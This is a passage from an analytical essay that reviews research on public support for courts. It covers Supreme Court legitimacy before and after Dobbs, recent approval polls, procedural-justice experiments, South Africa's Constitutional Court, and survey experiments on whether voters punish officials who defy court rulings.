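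Loyalty depended mostly on the second belief. People who thought that justices' political views affect their decisions were more loyal, while people who saw justices as ordinary politicians were less loyal. Gibson and Caldeira concluded that the public can accept judges who use their own values if they seem to do so sincerely and on principle. On this view, people object to politicians for saying whatever serves their careers, which a judge with strong convictions doesn't do.

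Part of this result could come from some respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they hear. On five of the six loyalty statements, agreeing counts against the Court. Agreeing that judges' political views have "little to do with" their decisions counts as a mechanical view of judging. Habitual agreers would therefore look both disloyal and naive about judges, which would produce the surprising link between loyalty and realism even if none existed. The same habit could explain why, before Gibson and Caldeira took the "politicians in robes" answers into account, people who agreed that judges have leeway or follow personal beliefs looked less loyal. Gibson and Caldeira explained this differently, saying that people heard an accusation of insincerity in those two questions. Under either explanation, the study gives good reason to doubt that loyalty requires a myth about judging,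 but less reason to think that realism increases loyalty.

### Does loyalty depend on agreeing with the court?

Researchers disagreed more sharply in the 2010s. In an article for the polling firm YouGov, Johnston and a co-author summarised the accepted view that the Court seems to stand above ordinary politics and that its legitimacy rests on things like support for democratic values, whatever people's own ideology. Bartels and Johnston (2013) argued in *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public* that earlier researchers had missed the influence of ideology because they looked for it in the wrong place.

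Americans disagree about which way the Court leans, and Bartels and Johnston argued that people could reasonably see its decisions as conservative, moderate or even liberal. If ideology affects loyalty to the Court, then loyalty should depend on the distance between a person's own views and where that person *thinks* the Court stands. Most earlier researchers instead assumed that the Court was conservative, so they expected liberals to be less loyal if ideology mattered.

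Comparing liberals with conservatives could hide a strong effect of perceived disagreement with the Court on loyalty to it. Suppose half of liberals think the Court is liberal and average 70 out of 100 on loyalty, while the other half think it is conservative and average 50. Conservatives split the same way, averaging 70 if they think the Court is conservative and 50 if they think it is liberal. Both groups then average 60, so a researcher who compares them will find no difference, even though perceived disagreement lowers loyalty by 20 points in each.

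In a national survey, Bartels and Johnston found that people who thought they disagreed with the Supreme Court saw it as substantially less legitimate. The survey alone could not establish which came first, because people who already dislike the Court for other reasons may also see its views as further from their own. Bartels and Johnston therefore added an experiment, and reported that displeasure with even a single decision reduced support for the Court.

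Gibson and Nelson (2015), in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy Grounded in Performance Satisfaction and Ideology?*, recognised that loyalty cannot protect courts that rule against the majority if it disappears when people dislike a ruling. They re-examined the connection between loyalty and ideology and found it much weaker than Bartels and Johnston had.

Both sides accepted that there was some connection, given the correlation of 0.33 in the eighteen-country study, but they disagreed about its size and about how quickly a bad decision could do damage. Displeasure just after reading about a ruling in an experiment may wear off within days, and it may never arise outside the experiment, where many people don't hear about most rulings. A YouGov survey taken soon after the Supreme Court upheld the Affordable Care Act in 2012 suggested that a person's own ideology determined whether the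 Court gained or lost her support only if she knew about the decision and which way it went, and if it changed her view of the Court's general ideology. Few rulings meet these conditions for most of the public.

### The Dobbs ruling

The Supreme Court met all of these conditions in June 2022, when it overturned *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and ended the federal right to abortion. Almost everyone heard about the decision, and its direction was clear.

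Gibson studied the aftermath in *Losing Legitimacy*, published in the *American Journal of Political Science*. He had argued for decades that single decisions do little harm, but he found a sizeable fall in diffuse support, perhaps the largest researchers had recorded. He suggested that the Court's legitimacy might be at greater risk than at any time since Franklin Roosevelt's attack on it in the 1930s. This evidence is unusually strong because it came from a leading defender of the opposite view and included questions about the institution, not only about approval.

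Matthew Levendusky and colleagues analyzed a long series of national surveys in *Has the Supreme Court Become Just Another Political Branch?* (2024). For many years, Democrats and Republicans both respected the Court, even when they disagreed with it. The study found that after *Dobbs* the parties moved sharply apart in their views of the Court's legitimacy as well as its performance.

About half of the fall in Democrats' favourability towards the Court came before *Dobbs*. According to Pew Research Center (2026), which counts independents who lean towards a party with that party, 65 percent of Democrats had a favourable opinion of the Court in April 2021. By January 2022, five months before the ruling, it had fallen to 46 percent, and by August it was 28 percent. Favourability isn't the same as diffuse support, but loyalty to the Court could also have started falling before the ruling. If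 so, a researcher who compared 2021 with late 2022 would attribute too much of the loss to *Dobbs*. The Court's new conservative majority, or its refusal in September 2021 to block a restrictive Texas abortion law, may have started the decline.

Opinions of this kind can also recover. In July 2015, after the Court upheld same-sex marriage and part of the Affordable Care Act, 33 percent of Republicans viewed it favourably. By January 2019, after President Trump appointed two justices, 82 percent did. If loyalty follows the same cycle more slowly, each party will defend the Court when the Court is on its side. This would be a serious problem for the public-support account, because a president most needs to please his own party's voters, and they are the most likely to be angry when the Court rules against him.

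*Dobbs* does not show that Bartels and Johnston were right about ordinary rulings. It took away a right that Americans had held for almost fifty years, on a subject that many people see as a moral one. The support that courts build up by pleasing different groups in turn may survive a series of small losses but not one this large. *Bush v. Gore* was not necessarily a fluke, either. The Court that ruled against Democrats in the 2000 election had also given them important victories, whereas by 2022 many Democrats probably expected to keep losing.

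### American polls in 2025 and 2026

Jones (2026), in *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*, reported that in Gallup's July poll 33 percent of American adults approved of how the Supreme Court was doing its job, the lowest figure in 26 years. Semafor's *Republicans drive SCOTUS approval to new low, poll finds* (2026) put disapproval at a record 61 percent and noted that Republicans' approval had fallen from 79 percent the previous September to 58 percent. The Court's rulings against President Trump's tariffs and his order restricting birthright citizenship may have contributed to the decline. Chalfant (2026), in *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds*, reported that approval was 34 percent in Gallup's September poll.

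A year earlier, in July 2025, Gallup had found a record gap of 64 points between the parties. Bloomberg Law's *Partisan Gap in Public Views on Supreme Court Hits Record Level* (2025) reported that 75 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats approved of the Court. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to 46 points because Republican approval fell, with no rise among Democrats.

Other pollsters got different results. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) also measures job approval, and Pew asks whether people have a favourable or unfavourable opinion.

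| Pollster and question | Date | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, job approval | July 2025 | 39% | 75% | 11% |
| Gallup, job approval | July 2026 | 33% | 58% | 12% |
| Marquette, job approval | March 2025 | 54% | 79% | 31% |
| Marquette, job approval | July 2026 | 47% | 74% | 22% |
| Pew, favourable opinion | August 2025 | 48% | 71% | 26% |
| Pew, favourable opinion | July 2026 | 45% | 69% | 25% |

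The fall in approval that Gallup measured came almost entirely from Republicans. In Marquette's polls, which start a few months earlier, approval fell further among Democrats than among Republicans, and Pew found hardly any change in either party. In July 2026, Marquette's overall approval figure was 14 points above Gallup's, although the questions were nearly the same. People with no opinion, who made up about 6 percent of Gallup's sample and none of Marquette's, could explain some of that gap but not all of it. The evidence is too weak to say that Republicans in general turned against the Court in 2026, since only Gallup found a large drop.

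In City Journal's *Don’t Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026), the legal commentator Ilya Shapiro argued that the Court's low approval reflects polarisation and falling trust in institutions generally, rather than a loss of legitimacy. He cited a Gallup finding that 27 percent of Americans were confident in the Court, which matched the average for the major institutions Gallup tracks and was three times the figure for Congress. When Marquette asked about thirteen decisions from the latest term, majorities supported eleven of them, including the ruling against the tariffs, which two thirds backed.

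That last result is odd if approval only reflects people's opinions of recent decisions. Perhaps people are still judging the Court by *Dobbs*, or by which president appointed the justices. Shapiro is right that approval polls can't prove a loss of legitimacy, but they can't rule one out either. He also thought the only measure of legitimacy that matters is whether the Court gets the law right. Opinion polls can't measure this legal legitimacy, but whether a government can safely ignore the Court depends on what people believe.

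In March 2025, Annenberg asked some of the standard questions about the Court as an institution. A quarter of adults agreed that it might be better to do away with the Court if it began making many rulings that most people disagreed with. Twenty-eight percent supported removing justices who consistently make unpopular decisions, 34 percent wanted to reduce the Court's right to decide certain controversial issues, and 55 percent thought the Court was too mixed up in politics.

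In the same survey, 59 percent said they had little or no trust in the Court to act in the best interests of "people like you", but only 25 percent would consider abolishing it. At least a third of the sample therefore distrusted the Court but did not agree to get rid of it, a combination that the theory of diffuse support predicts. Most respondents thought a president should not be free to ignore court rulings, though it is easier to say this in a survey than to vote against a president who ignores them.

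A long-term decline in loyalty is harder to establish. Annenberg's trust figure fell from 75 percent in 2005 to 41 percent in March 2025. In 2005–06, Gibson and Caldeira found that 75.6 percent opposed abolishing the Court, so at most 24.4 percent favoured it, very close to Annenberg's 25 percent. But that 24.4 percent included undecided respondents, so the share who favoured abolition may have been much smaller. The two surveys also used different methods and worded their statements about removing justices differently. Hostility to the Court may therefore have barely changed or increased substantially.

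When Annenberg asked Americans about the courts in their own states, 52 percent trusted them, compared with 41 percent who trusted the Supreme Court, and fewer wanted to abolish them. Yet 39 percent would remove state judges for consistently unpopular decisions, compared with 28 percent for Supreme Court justices. Many states elect their judges, so people there may see removing an unpopular one as normal rather than as an attack on the court. A researcher who treats support for removal as equally disloyal everywhere could misjudge which courts have the public's support.

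Annenberg did its survey before the Supreme Court ruled on tariffs and birthright citizenship, so its results cannot show whether those rulings made Republicans less loyal to the Court. Pew's question about the Court's power is a better test. In July 2026, 22 percent of Republicans said the Court had too much power, compared with 24 percent the year before. This figure would probably have risen if Republicans had begun to want a weaker Court. But it is only a partial test, because Pew also found no large fall in Republicans' general opinion of the Court, so there was little disappointment that could have reduced their loyalty.

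Among Democrats, the share who said the Court had too much power fell from 62 to 43 percent between July 2024 and July 2026, while the share with a favourable opinion of it barely moved, from 24 to 25 percent. Democrats may have become less worried about the Court's power because a Republican president had taken office and they could see some use for judges who might restrain him. This is some evidence that opinions about the Court's power can change separately from opinions about its work. It also gives some reason to doubt that loyalty to the Court holds steady whoever is president, as it is supposed to.

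## Experiments on whether people accept rulings they dislike

People who say they would never abolish a court may still refuse to accept its next ruling. Researchers have therefore asked people how they would respond to a decision they dislike, and compared their answers with their loyalty to the court. A 1989 study of this kind started an argument about whether people accept rulings because they think the court's procedures are fair or because they feel a more general attachment to the court.

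### Fair procedure or general loyalty

Gibson's *Understandings of Justice* (1989) used a 1987 national survey. Interviewers asked Americans which political group they disliked most, then asked them to imagine that this group wanted to demonstrate in their neighbourhood. About 14 percent said they would be likely to try to stop the demonstration even if that meant breaking the law. When interviewers added that the Supreme Court had ruled that it should go ahead, 12 percent still said so. Gibson found that people loyal to the Court were somewhat more willing to accept the ruling, but their opinions of the Court's procedures made little difference.

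Tom Tyler had found earlier that people's opinions of police officers and judges depended heavily on whether they thought those officials acted fairly. Tyler and Rasinski reanalyzed Gibson's data in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* (1991). They argued that people who think the Court decides fairly, by hearing all sides and gathering the relevant information, become more loyal to it, and that this loyalty in turn makes them more willing to accept its rulings.

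Gibson's method would have missed such an effect. He put fairness and loyalty into the same equation, so he was in effect comparing people who were equally loyal but disagreed about the Court's fairness. If fairness matters because it increases loyalty, this comparison removes the effect. Similarly, someone who compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged might conclude that smoking does little harm to breathing.

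Tyler and Rasinski found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and loyalty, and one of 0.15 between loyalty and acceptance. If fairness affects acceptance only through loyalty, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be the product of these two, or about 0.06. The measured correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero but close to what their account predicted.

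Gibson, in *Institutional Legitimacy, Procedural Justice, and Compliance with Supreme Court Decisions* (1991), replied that people may think the Supreme Court's procedures are fair because they already support the Court, rather than the other way round. Most people know very little about how the Court works, so someone who already admires it will probably guess, if asked, that it hears all sides. Gibson thought people's loyalty came from childhood, their basic political values and years of liking or disliking the Court's decisions. He accepted that procedure could matter more to people with a case in court, because they see it for themselves.

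The correlations fit Gibson's account just as well. If loyalty causes people both to believe that the Court is fair and to accept its rulings, the expected correlation between fairness and acceptance is again 0.42 × 0.15. A bigger survey of the same kind would not have helped, since both accounts predict the same correlations. To choose between them, a researcher has to change people's opinion of the Court's fairness and see whether their loyalty changes too.

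If Tyler and Rasinski are right, judges can win acceptance by hearing all sides and being open about how they reach decisions. But on Gibson's account, this openness will do little to win acceptance among the many people who never look at how courts decide.

Both sides were arguing about a small effect, however. At a correlation of 0.15, loyalty accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in people's willingness to accept the ruling, perhaps partly because few people were willing to break the law. The drop from 14 to 12 percent represents about a dozen of the 606 people in the analysis.

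### An attempt to settle the causal order

Mondak (1993), in *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice*, tried to settle the question with an experiment. In April 1992, interviewers telephoned 150 people in the Pittsburgh area, whom Mondak had randomly divided into three groups. One group heard a neutral introduction before answering questions about the Supreme Court. Another heard that more than 800 political leaders, including all four living ex-presidents, had signed a statement praising the Court's fair procedures. The third heard about a similar statement that urged Americans to reject proposals to abolish the Court or reduce its powers.

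As intended, the statement about procedures raised people's opinion of the Court's fairness, by 0.54 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers are spread). On Tyler and Rasinski's account, loyalty should then have risen by about 0.23. It rose by only 0.075, which could easily have been due to chance. Mondak concluded that their hypothesis must "either be reformulated or discarded".

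This conclusion was too strong. The comparison involved only 88 people, and Mondak's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.33 to +0.48. The predicted rise of 0.23 lies well inside that range. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that fairness has a large effect on loyalty, but it was too small to rule out the effect that Tyler and Rasinski expected.

The experiment could not test Gibson's account because the statement defending the Court's powers did not make people more loyal. Perhaps loyalty is too stable for a short message to change. The statement also listed the critics' proposals before rejecting them, and there was some evidence that it pushed people towards both extremes. Researchers in this field can't easily make a random half of their participants loyal to a court, so they usually vary something else and measure the loyalty people already have.

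### Bush v. Gore and the effect of judicial symbols

We can't tell from *Bush v. Gore* why people accepted the result, because Al Gore conceded the day after the decision and even his angriest supporters could do little once he had. Yet those who think loyalty produces acceptance often cite the case, and a text from the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science research, calls it the theory's "poster-child".

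Gibson, Caldeira and Lester Spence ran a survey experiment after the ruling to test the theory more directly, and published it in 2005 as *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* *Losing but Accepting* (Gibson, Lodge and Woodson, 2014) cites it as one of the American studies supporting the claim that legitimacy can lead people to accept decisions they dislike. It also cites the study as evidence that the Court's influence is limited, because a ruling is unlikely to change people's minds about the issue itself if they think the ruling rests on partisan politics. This fits the survey finding that people are less loyal to the Court when they see its justices as ordinary politicians.

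The 2014 study tested positivity theory's claim that robes and courtrooms teach people to see courts as different from other institutions. Its participants were American-born members of an online survey panel. Each chose the most important of three issues: government monitoring of internet searches without a warrant, sales tax on online purchases, or automatic citizenship for children born in the United States to foreigners and illegal immigrants. After stating their position on that issue, each read that the Supreme Court had ruled the other way. A random half saw images of a gavel, the Court's building and the nine justices in their robes on the screen, while the others saw abstract shapes of similar size.

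The researchers then asked people whether they accepted the decision as final or wanted to challenge it. They also asked whether people would support amending the Constitution to overturn it, appointing more judges who shared their view, or removing the justices who had voted against it. About three quarters supported an amendment, and roughly two thirds wanted to challenge the decision. Most people sided with the Court only on the question of removing justices.

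Loyalty, measured earlier in the survey, had a correlation of 0.42 with acceptance, much stronger than the 0.15 in the 1987 data. But the two studies measured acceptance very differently, and refusing to break up a demonstration is not much like refusing to support an amendment. The newer questions are also closer to the ones researchers use to measure loyalty. Someone who wants to remove justices for unpopular decisions in general will probably want to remove them for this one, so part of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

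On average, the symbols made no difference to acceptance. They affected how strongly acceptance was related to loyalty, but only among the two thirds of participants who rarely read or heard news about the Court. The table shows the estimated difference in acceptance between the least and most loyal people, with loyalty and acceptance both scored from 0 to 1.

| How often people followed news about the Court | Saw abstract shapes | Saw judicial symbols |
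|---|---|---|
| Less than "somewhat often" | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| At least "somewhat often" | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson suggested that people who follow the Court already connect its name with fairness and legitimacy, while others need a reminder. The robes and gavel also reminded people of negative feelings, and made those with little loyalty to the Court less willing to accept the ruling. On this evidence, ceremony strengthens whatever opinion people already have, so a distrusted court might do better with less of it.

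The study also reported that symbols stopped disappointment from turning into resistance, but this finding is less convincing. The researchers inferred people's disappointment instead of asking about it. They asked how warmly people felt towards the Court just before announcing the decision, and assumed that those with the warmest feelings would be the most disappointed. The symbols had already been on the screen by then, so they could have affected the answers.

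The researchers acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of what the symbols made people think about. They also randomly assigned only the symbols, not loyalty. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reminders of a court's authority can activate people's loyalty to it, but the link between loyalty and acceptance is still a correlation, as it was in 1987.

Even if loyalty produces acceptance, a court may not be able to rely on it indefinitely. *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* (2023) revisits Mondak's idea that legitimacy is a kind of political capital, which the Supreme Court uses up when it persuades people to accept unpopular rulings. An experiment with a single ruling can't detect this loss, because people may accept one unwelcome decision but become less patient after several.

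### A new court with little loyalty

Most of this research is about the U.S. Supreme Court, which has had two centuries to build support. South Africa's Constitutional Court decided its first case in 1995, just after the end of apartheid. In *Defenders of Democracy?*, Gibson and Caldeira (2003) used a national survey to test whether South Africans would accept the Court's decision in a civil liberties dispute if they disliked it. Among people who had heard of the Court, only 27.9 percent supported it as an institution.

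Gibson and Caldeira found "only conditional support" for the idea that a legitimate court can get people to accept decisions they dislike. What little loyalty the Court had did not readily lead people to accept its rulings. The researchers concluded that the Court was apparently unable to act as a "veto player", an institution that can block what others want to do.

Yet the Court blocked the government, and the government obeyed. In 2002 it held that the health department's programme on mother-to-child transmission of HIV was unconstitutional, and it later ruled against marriage laws that excluded same-sex couples. Bassok (2015), in *South African Constitutional Doctors with Low Public Support*, quotes the legal scholar Theunis Roux's finding that governments enforced all of the Court's politically controversial decisions in its first decade. If so, the government carried out the Court's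 rulings even though citizens had little loyalty to the Court and were reluctant to accept its decisions.

In an earlier article, *Principle and pragmatism on the Constitutional Court of South Africa*, Roux (2009) attributed this to the dominance of the African National Congress (ANC), which won almost 70 percent of the vote in 2004. People supported the ANC because of its history as a liberation movement, so a rival party had little to gain by campaigning against an unpopular court. The judges could largely ignore public opinion as long as they managed their relationship with the government. Roux found that they sometimes compromised on principle to avoid confronting it directly. The perfect record is therefore partly due to the judges' caution, as one would expect from Vanberg's model.

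Caution can't be the whole explanation, since the Court sometimes ruled against the government on important matters. The insurance theory doesn't explain much either, because the ANC had little reason to expect to lose power. Bassok argued that South Africa's leaders obeyed because they regarded the judges as experts, much as a patient follows a doctor's advice even when the treatment hurts. He thought Hamilton also meant expertise when he wrote of a court's "judgment", and that scholars began to replace expertise with public support only after opinion polls made that support measurable.

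President Nelson Mandela's response to an early defeat in South Africa's Constitutional Court fits Bassok's account. According to UCT News' *SA's Constitutional Court at 30*, he lost a case about the first local elections after apartheid to a provincial government that was a remnant of the old regime. He said on television that the Court had the last word in such disputes, and he complied at once. Mandela was so popular that he probably had little to fear from voters, although he may have wanted to set an example for less popular successors.

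South Africa is also a useful test of Carrubba's prediction that public support grows after governments start obeying a court. Roux reported that support had reached 34 percent by 2004, about six points higher than in 1997. But Gibson, who did both surveys, concluded that the Court had not broadened its support. Perhaps seven years was too short, or perhaps few people noticed that the government was obeying the Court.

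South African courts did have some public backing. Afrobarometer's *Public trust in SA courts weakening* reports that a majority of South Africans expressed trust in the courts in every survey it ran before 2021, when 53 percent said they had little or no trust. Trust in the courts in general isn't the same as loyalty to the Constitutional Court, but a government that saw those figures might still have expected some trouble if it openly ignored the judges.

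### Accepting a ruling and making a government obey it

Gibson wrote in 1991 of "compliance (or acquiescence)" as if they were the same thing. In his survey they nearly were, because the people who might disobey the Court's ruling were private citizens thinking of breaking up a demonstration. But most constitutional rulings are addressed to officials. Suppose the Court allows the demonstration and the mayor bans it anyway. We can estimate from the survey how many neighbours would have tried to stop the demonstration themselves, but not how many would vote against the mayor. A neighbour who dislikes the group but would never break the law may welcome the mayor's ban.

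The later questions about amendments and new judges have a different problem. Campaigning for a constitutional amendment is a lawful response to losing a case, and its supporters may firmly believe that the government must obey the ruling in the meantime. The 2014 study would count such a supporter as unwilling to accept the decision, even though she might vote against a president who ignored it.

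Citizens' acceptance can still make defiance less attractive. If many Bavarians had accepted the crucifix ruling, their premier would have had much less to gain by resisting it. In the simplified model, acceptance reduces *b*, the government's gain from keeping its policy, but does not by itself increase *c*, the public penalty for being caught. Suppose the mayor would gain 4 by banning the demonstration, but only 2 if half of its opponents accept the ruling. If the expected penalty for defiance is 3, their acceptance makes him obey. If there is no penalty, he bans the demonstration either way.

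Public acceptance of a ruling could even make it easier for officials to disobey it. People who think a dispute is settled have less reason to check whether the government has complied, so evasion becomes harder to detect. Some people may also accept the ruling because they tend to go along with whoever is in charge, and they might accept the government's refusal to obey it just as easily.

Loyalty to a court may therefore involve both a willingness to put up with its decisions and a willingness to defend it. The 1987 survey mostly measured opposition to weakening the Court. Only one of its five loyalty statements was about acting to defend the Court. It said that people should do everything they can to defeat any proposal to abolish the Court, but an official can ignore a ruling without proposing abolition.

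## Experiments on whether voters punish officials who defy courts

When Driscoll and Nelson began their work, few researchers had asked voters about officials who defy courts, such as a mayor who bans a demonstration that the Supreme Court has allowed. Researchers have to ask about the official to learn whether voters would turn against him or her.

Researchers have since run several experiments in which a politician attacks a court or ignores its ruling. In most, voters punished the politician to some degree, at least in the United States and Germany, though in one they seem to have rewarded defiance.

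### Penalties for attacking a court

Driscoll and Nelson ran an experiment in August 2021 with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Each person read about a sitting U.S. senator who backed a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on controversial issues such as abortion and school prayer, opposed that plan, or issued a statement honouring the Court. The experiment randomly varied what the senator did and whether he belonged to the respondent's party, belonged to the other party or had no stated party. Respondents then said whether they approved of his position and of him, and whether they would help him and vote for him. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

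When people did not know his party, the senator who attacked the Court scored 0.29. That was 0.14 lower than the senator who defended the Court and 0.19 lower than the one who honoured it, a drop of about half a standard deviation. But the score includes people's opinion of the position itself, so some of the drop may come from people who disliked the plan without holding it against the senator.

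People also punished senators from their own party about as much as senators from the other party. The penalty for own-party senators was smaller than for senators of unknown party when measured against a senator who defended the Court, but not when measured against one who honoured it. The evidence that sharing a party shrinks the penalty is therefore mixed.

The senator benefited much more from his own partisans liking him better to begin with. If he attacked the Court, they still gave him 0.42 on average, about the same as people gave a senator of unknown party who defended it. A senator from the other party who attacked the Court got 0.19.

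Driscoll and Nelson also asked people to divide an imaginary $1,000 between the senator, his challenger from the other major party and a different Senate race. The table shows how the average donation changed when the senator attacked the Court instead of defending it.

| Senator's party | To the senator | To his challenger | To another race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | −$132 | +$134 | No clear change |
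| Respondent's own | −$104 | +$29 | +$75 |
| The other party | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

People who did not know the senator's party moved their money to his opponent. Those who shared his party mostly moved it to another race, where it would not help to unseat him. Those from the opposing party barely reacted, probably because they were already giving him so little. The difference between withdrawing support and switching sides also matters in an election, because a supporter who stays home reduces a candidate's lead by one vote, while one who switches reduces it by two.

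Most of the punishment came from the third of respondents who were most loyal to the Court. They marked the attacker down by about 0.20 compared with the defender. Driscoll and Nelson found no such penalty among the other two thirds. The pattern held after they controlled for education and political interest, although they could not assign loyalty at random.

If this is right, average loyalty is a poor measure of how well the public protects a court. Suppose everyone in one country scores 60 out of 100 on loyalty, while in another a third of people score 90 and the rest score 45. Both countries average 60, but only the second has many people who would probably punish an attack on the court.

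In an earlier experiment, from November 2019, Driscoll and Nelson tested how voters weigh attacks on the Court against other things they care about. They showed each of 1,000 users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, fifteen pairs of invented candidates. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the candidates' positions varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each position changed a candidate's chance of being chosen.

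| Candidate's position or party | Change in chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Attacks the Court, in a primary within the respondent's party | −6 |
| Attacks the Court, in a general election | −4 |
| Attacks the Court, in a general election, among the most loyal third | −15 |
| Supports gun background checks or protection for LGBT people, in a general election | +13 to +15 |
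| Belongs to the respondent's party | About +25 |

A loss of 4 points would decide a close election. But Driscoll and Nelson pointed out that half of the winners of open seats in Congress get more than 60 percent of the vote, so many politicians could lose 4 points and still win. Candidates who attacked the Court still won 59.5 percent of their contests among voters of their own party. In this experiment, the penalty was the same size whether or not voters shared the candidate's party.

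Both experiments came before *Dobbs* widened the gap between the parties in their loyalty to the Court. They also tested open proposals to weaken the Court, which voters may regard as ordinary politics. Congress has often limited which cases federal courts can hear. Driscoll and Nelson cite a count of 378 provisions that did so between 1943 and 2005. Ignoring a ruling more clearly breaks the law, so voters might punish it more.

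### Defying a ruling in four countries

Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson directly tested how people respond to defiance in the experiments for their 2025 book. They used the Covid-19 pandemic because governments everywhere were imposing similar restrictions and courts were reviewing them, so they could tell nearly the same story in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary. In *Public Support for the Rule of Law*, Nelson and Krehbiel described an experiment in which people read about a constitutionally doubtful national lockdown challenged in the country's highest court. The court either approved the lockdown or struck it down, and when the court struck it down, the government went ahead anyway.

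In another scenario, the executive approved a vaccine faster than the law allowed. Nelson explained in Penn State's *Professor’s new book examines public perceptions of independent courts* that most people feel obliged to tell a survey they favour the rule of law. The researchers therefore gave respondents a reason to want the law broken.

Americans and Germans supported the lockdown less when the government had defied the court than when the court had approved the lockdown. This gap could mean that defiance lowered support or that approval raised it. But Driscoll told Grossmann that a court's approval did not affect people's acceptance of a policy in any of the four countries, so the gap seems to be a penalty for defiance.

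Nelson called the effect of defying a court on people's acceptance of a policy "small to moderate", and it depended on how strongly they valued the rule of law. Americans who valued it least were as willing to accept a policy when the government had defied a court to carry it out as when it had not.

The researchers found no penalty in any of four experiments in Poland and Hungary, even among the people most committed to the rule of law. Nelson and Krehbiel's explanation is that people dismiss a court's rulings as political when it has lost its independence, so a ruling against the government gives them no new reason to think the government has done wrong.

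The result fits this explanation, but it comes from only four countries, and the researchers could not assign judicial independence at random. Poland and Hungary also differed from the other two in how often their governments had already broken constitutional limits. By 2021, when the surveys ran there, voters may have become used to such violations. Some may also have found it hard to believe that their court would rule against the government. A stronger test would be an experiment within one country that varied what people read about how the judges got their jobs.

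The researchers also replaced the court with a legislature that objected to the executive's action, and the public did not respond in the same way. This is evidence that people were reacting to a court's judgment in particular rather than to objections in general.

However, Nelson and Krehbiel measured support for the lockdown. Someone can think a government was wrong to go ahead and still vote for it, so the government may lose fewer votes than one would expect from the fall in support for the policy. Driscoll and Nelson asked about voting, but only after an attack on the Court's powers. Neither set of results gives a direct estimate of how many votes a government would lose by ignoring a ruling.

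The book's findings on party loyalty were encouraging. The researchers varied the party of the executive and of the person who brought the case, and neither changed the main result. But they grew nervous as the book went to press in early 2025, and ran a new survey about President Trump. Democrats already opposed his actions so strongly that he lost no further support among them by ignoring a court. Only Republicans could punish him by withdrawing support, and Nelson said that not many of them got upset when Trump challenged the rule of law.

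Krehbiel thought the Supreme Court might have an advantage here. Republicans can easily dismiss a Biden-appointed district judge, but they might find it harder to dismiss a conservative majority that includes Trump's own appointees. On this view, a court that leans towards the president's party is better placed to restrain him, if it is willing to rule against him.

Nelson later told Penn State that, based on preliminary data, Democrats and Republicans may no longer be equally committed to the rule of law. If that finding holds up, the American results from the pandemic may overstate the penalty a president would face today.

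### An experiment in which partisans favoured defiance

Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024), in *Executives Strike Back*, reported almost the opposite result. They recruited 810 Americans through Prolific, an online survey service, and gave each one of three texts. The first was a short paragraph on an unrelated subject. The other two looked like newspaper articles about a political party that had lost Supreme Court cases and was threatening to ignore the rulings.

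The Democratic version cited Court rulings that struck down student debt relief and ended the federal right to abortion, among others. In this version, President Biden and Democratic governors responded that they would not respect or enforce rulings that conflicted with fundamental rights. The Republican version cited rulings on the border wall, Alabama's electoral districts and guns, and attributed nearly the same statement to Trump and Republican governors.

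Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for a president who ignored a Supreme Court decision, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

| Respondents | Unrelated text | Article about their own party | Article about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.57 | 4.40 | 2.75 |
| Republicans | 2.16 | 3.37 | 1.96 |

Democrats and Republicans both became more willing to vote for a defiant president after reading that the Court had ruled against their side. Democrats also became less willing after reading about Republican defiance. Republicans' willingness fell after reading about Democratic defiance, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Montgomery and colleagues concluded that partisans reward leaders who ignore a Court decision that hurt their party.

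"Reward" is too strong a word for these results. Even after reading about their own party's losses, Republicans on average remained unlikely to vote for a president who defied the Court, and Democrats were only just above the midpoint. More importantly, we can't tell whether defiance was rewarded or punished, because nobody read about a leader who complained about the Court and then obeyed it. Democrats who read the article gave the defiant president a 4.40, which would be a penalty if they would have given an obedient president a 5, but a reward if they would have given an obedient president a 4.

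The question also did not say which president people should imagine. Biden was in office when the researchers registered their plans in July 2023, so a Republican who had read the unrelated text may have pictured Biden ignoring the Court, while one who had read about Trump's threats probably pictured Trump. Republicans who read the Republican article gave "the President" higher job approval ratings, and Montgomery and colleagues suspected that they were thinking of Trump. Part of the apparent support for defiance may therefore reflect a change in which president people had in mind.

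The experiment nevertheless tests how voters respond to reasons for ignoring a court, which the vignettes about lockdowns and senators mostly left out. A president who ignores a court will give voters such reasons, probably that the judges are partisan and have taken away people's rights, as in both articles. Those messages clearly shifted opinion, although we can't tell whether the lost cases, the talk of rights or the leaders' threats had the largest effect.

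A May 2025 poll also suggests that leaders can affect how their supporters see a dispute with judges. Marquette Law School asked whether judges should face impeachment for ruling against Trump's actions, and 30 percent of Americans said yes. The overall figure was the same whether the question attributed the idea to members of Congress or to Trump, but Republicans were more likely to support impeachment when the question attributed it to Trump.

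### Whether the experiments conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the experiments compared different things. Driscoll and Nelson kept the senator the same and varied what he did to the Court. Montgomery and colleagues asked all participants about a president who ignored the Court, and varied what participants read beforehand. A president could lose some of his own supporters by defying a ruling, as Driscoll and Nelson's experiment suggests, but lose fewer if he first convinced them that the judges had wronged them.

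In the simplified game, the president therefore partly controls the public cost *c*. A month of speeches against the judges might lower it enough for him to defy them, even if the court looked safe in earlier surveys.

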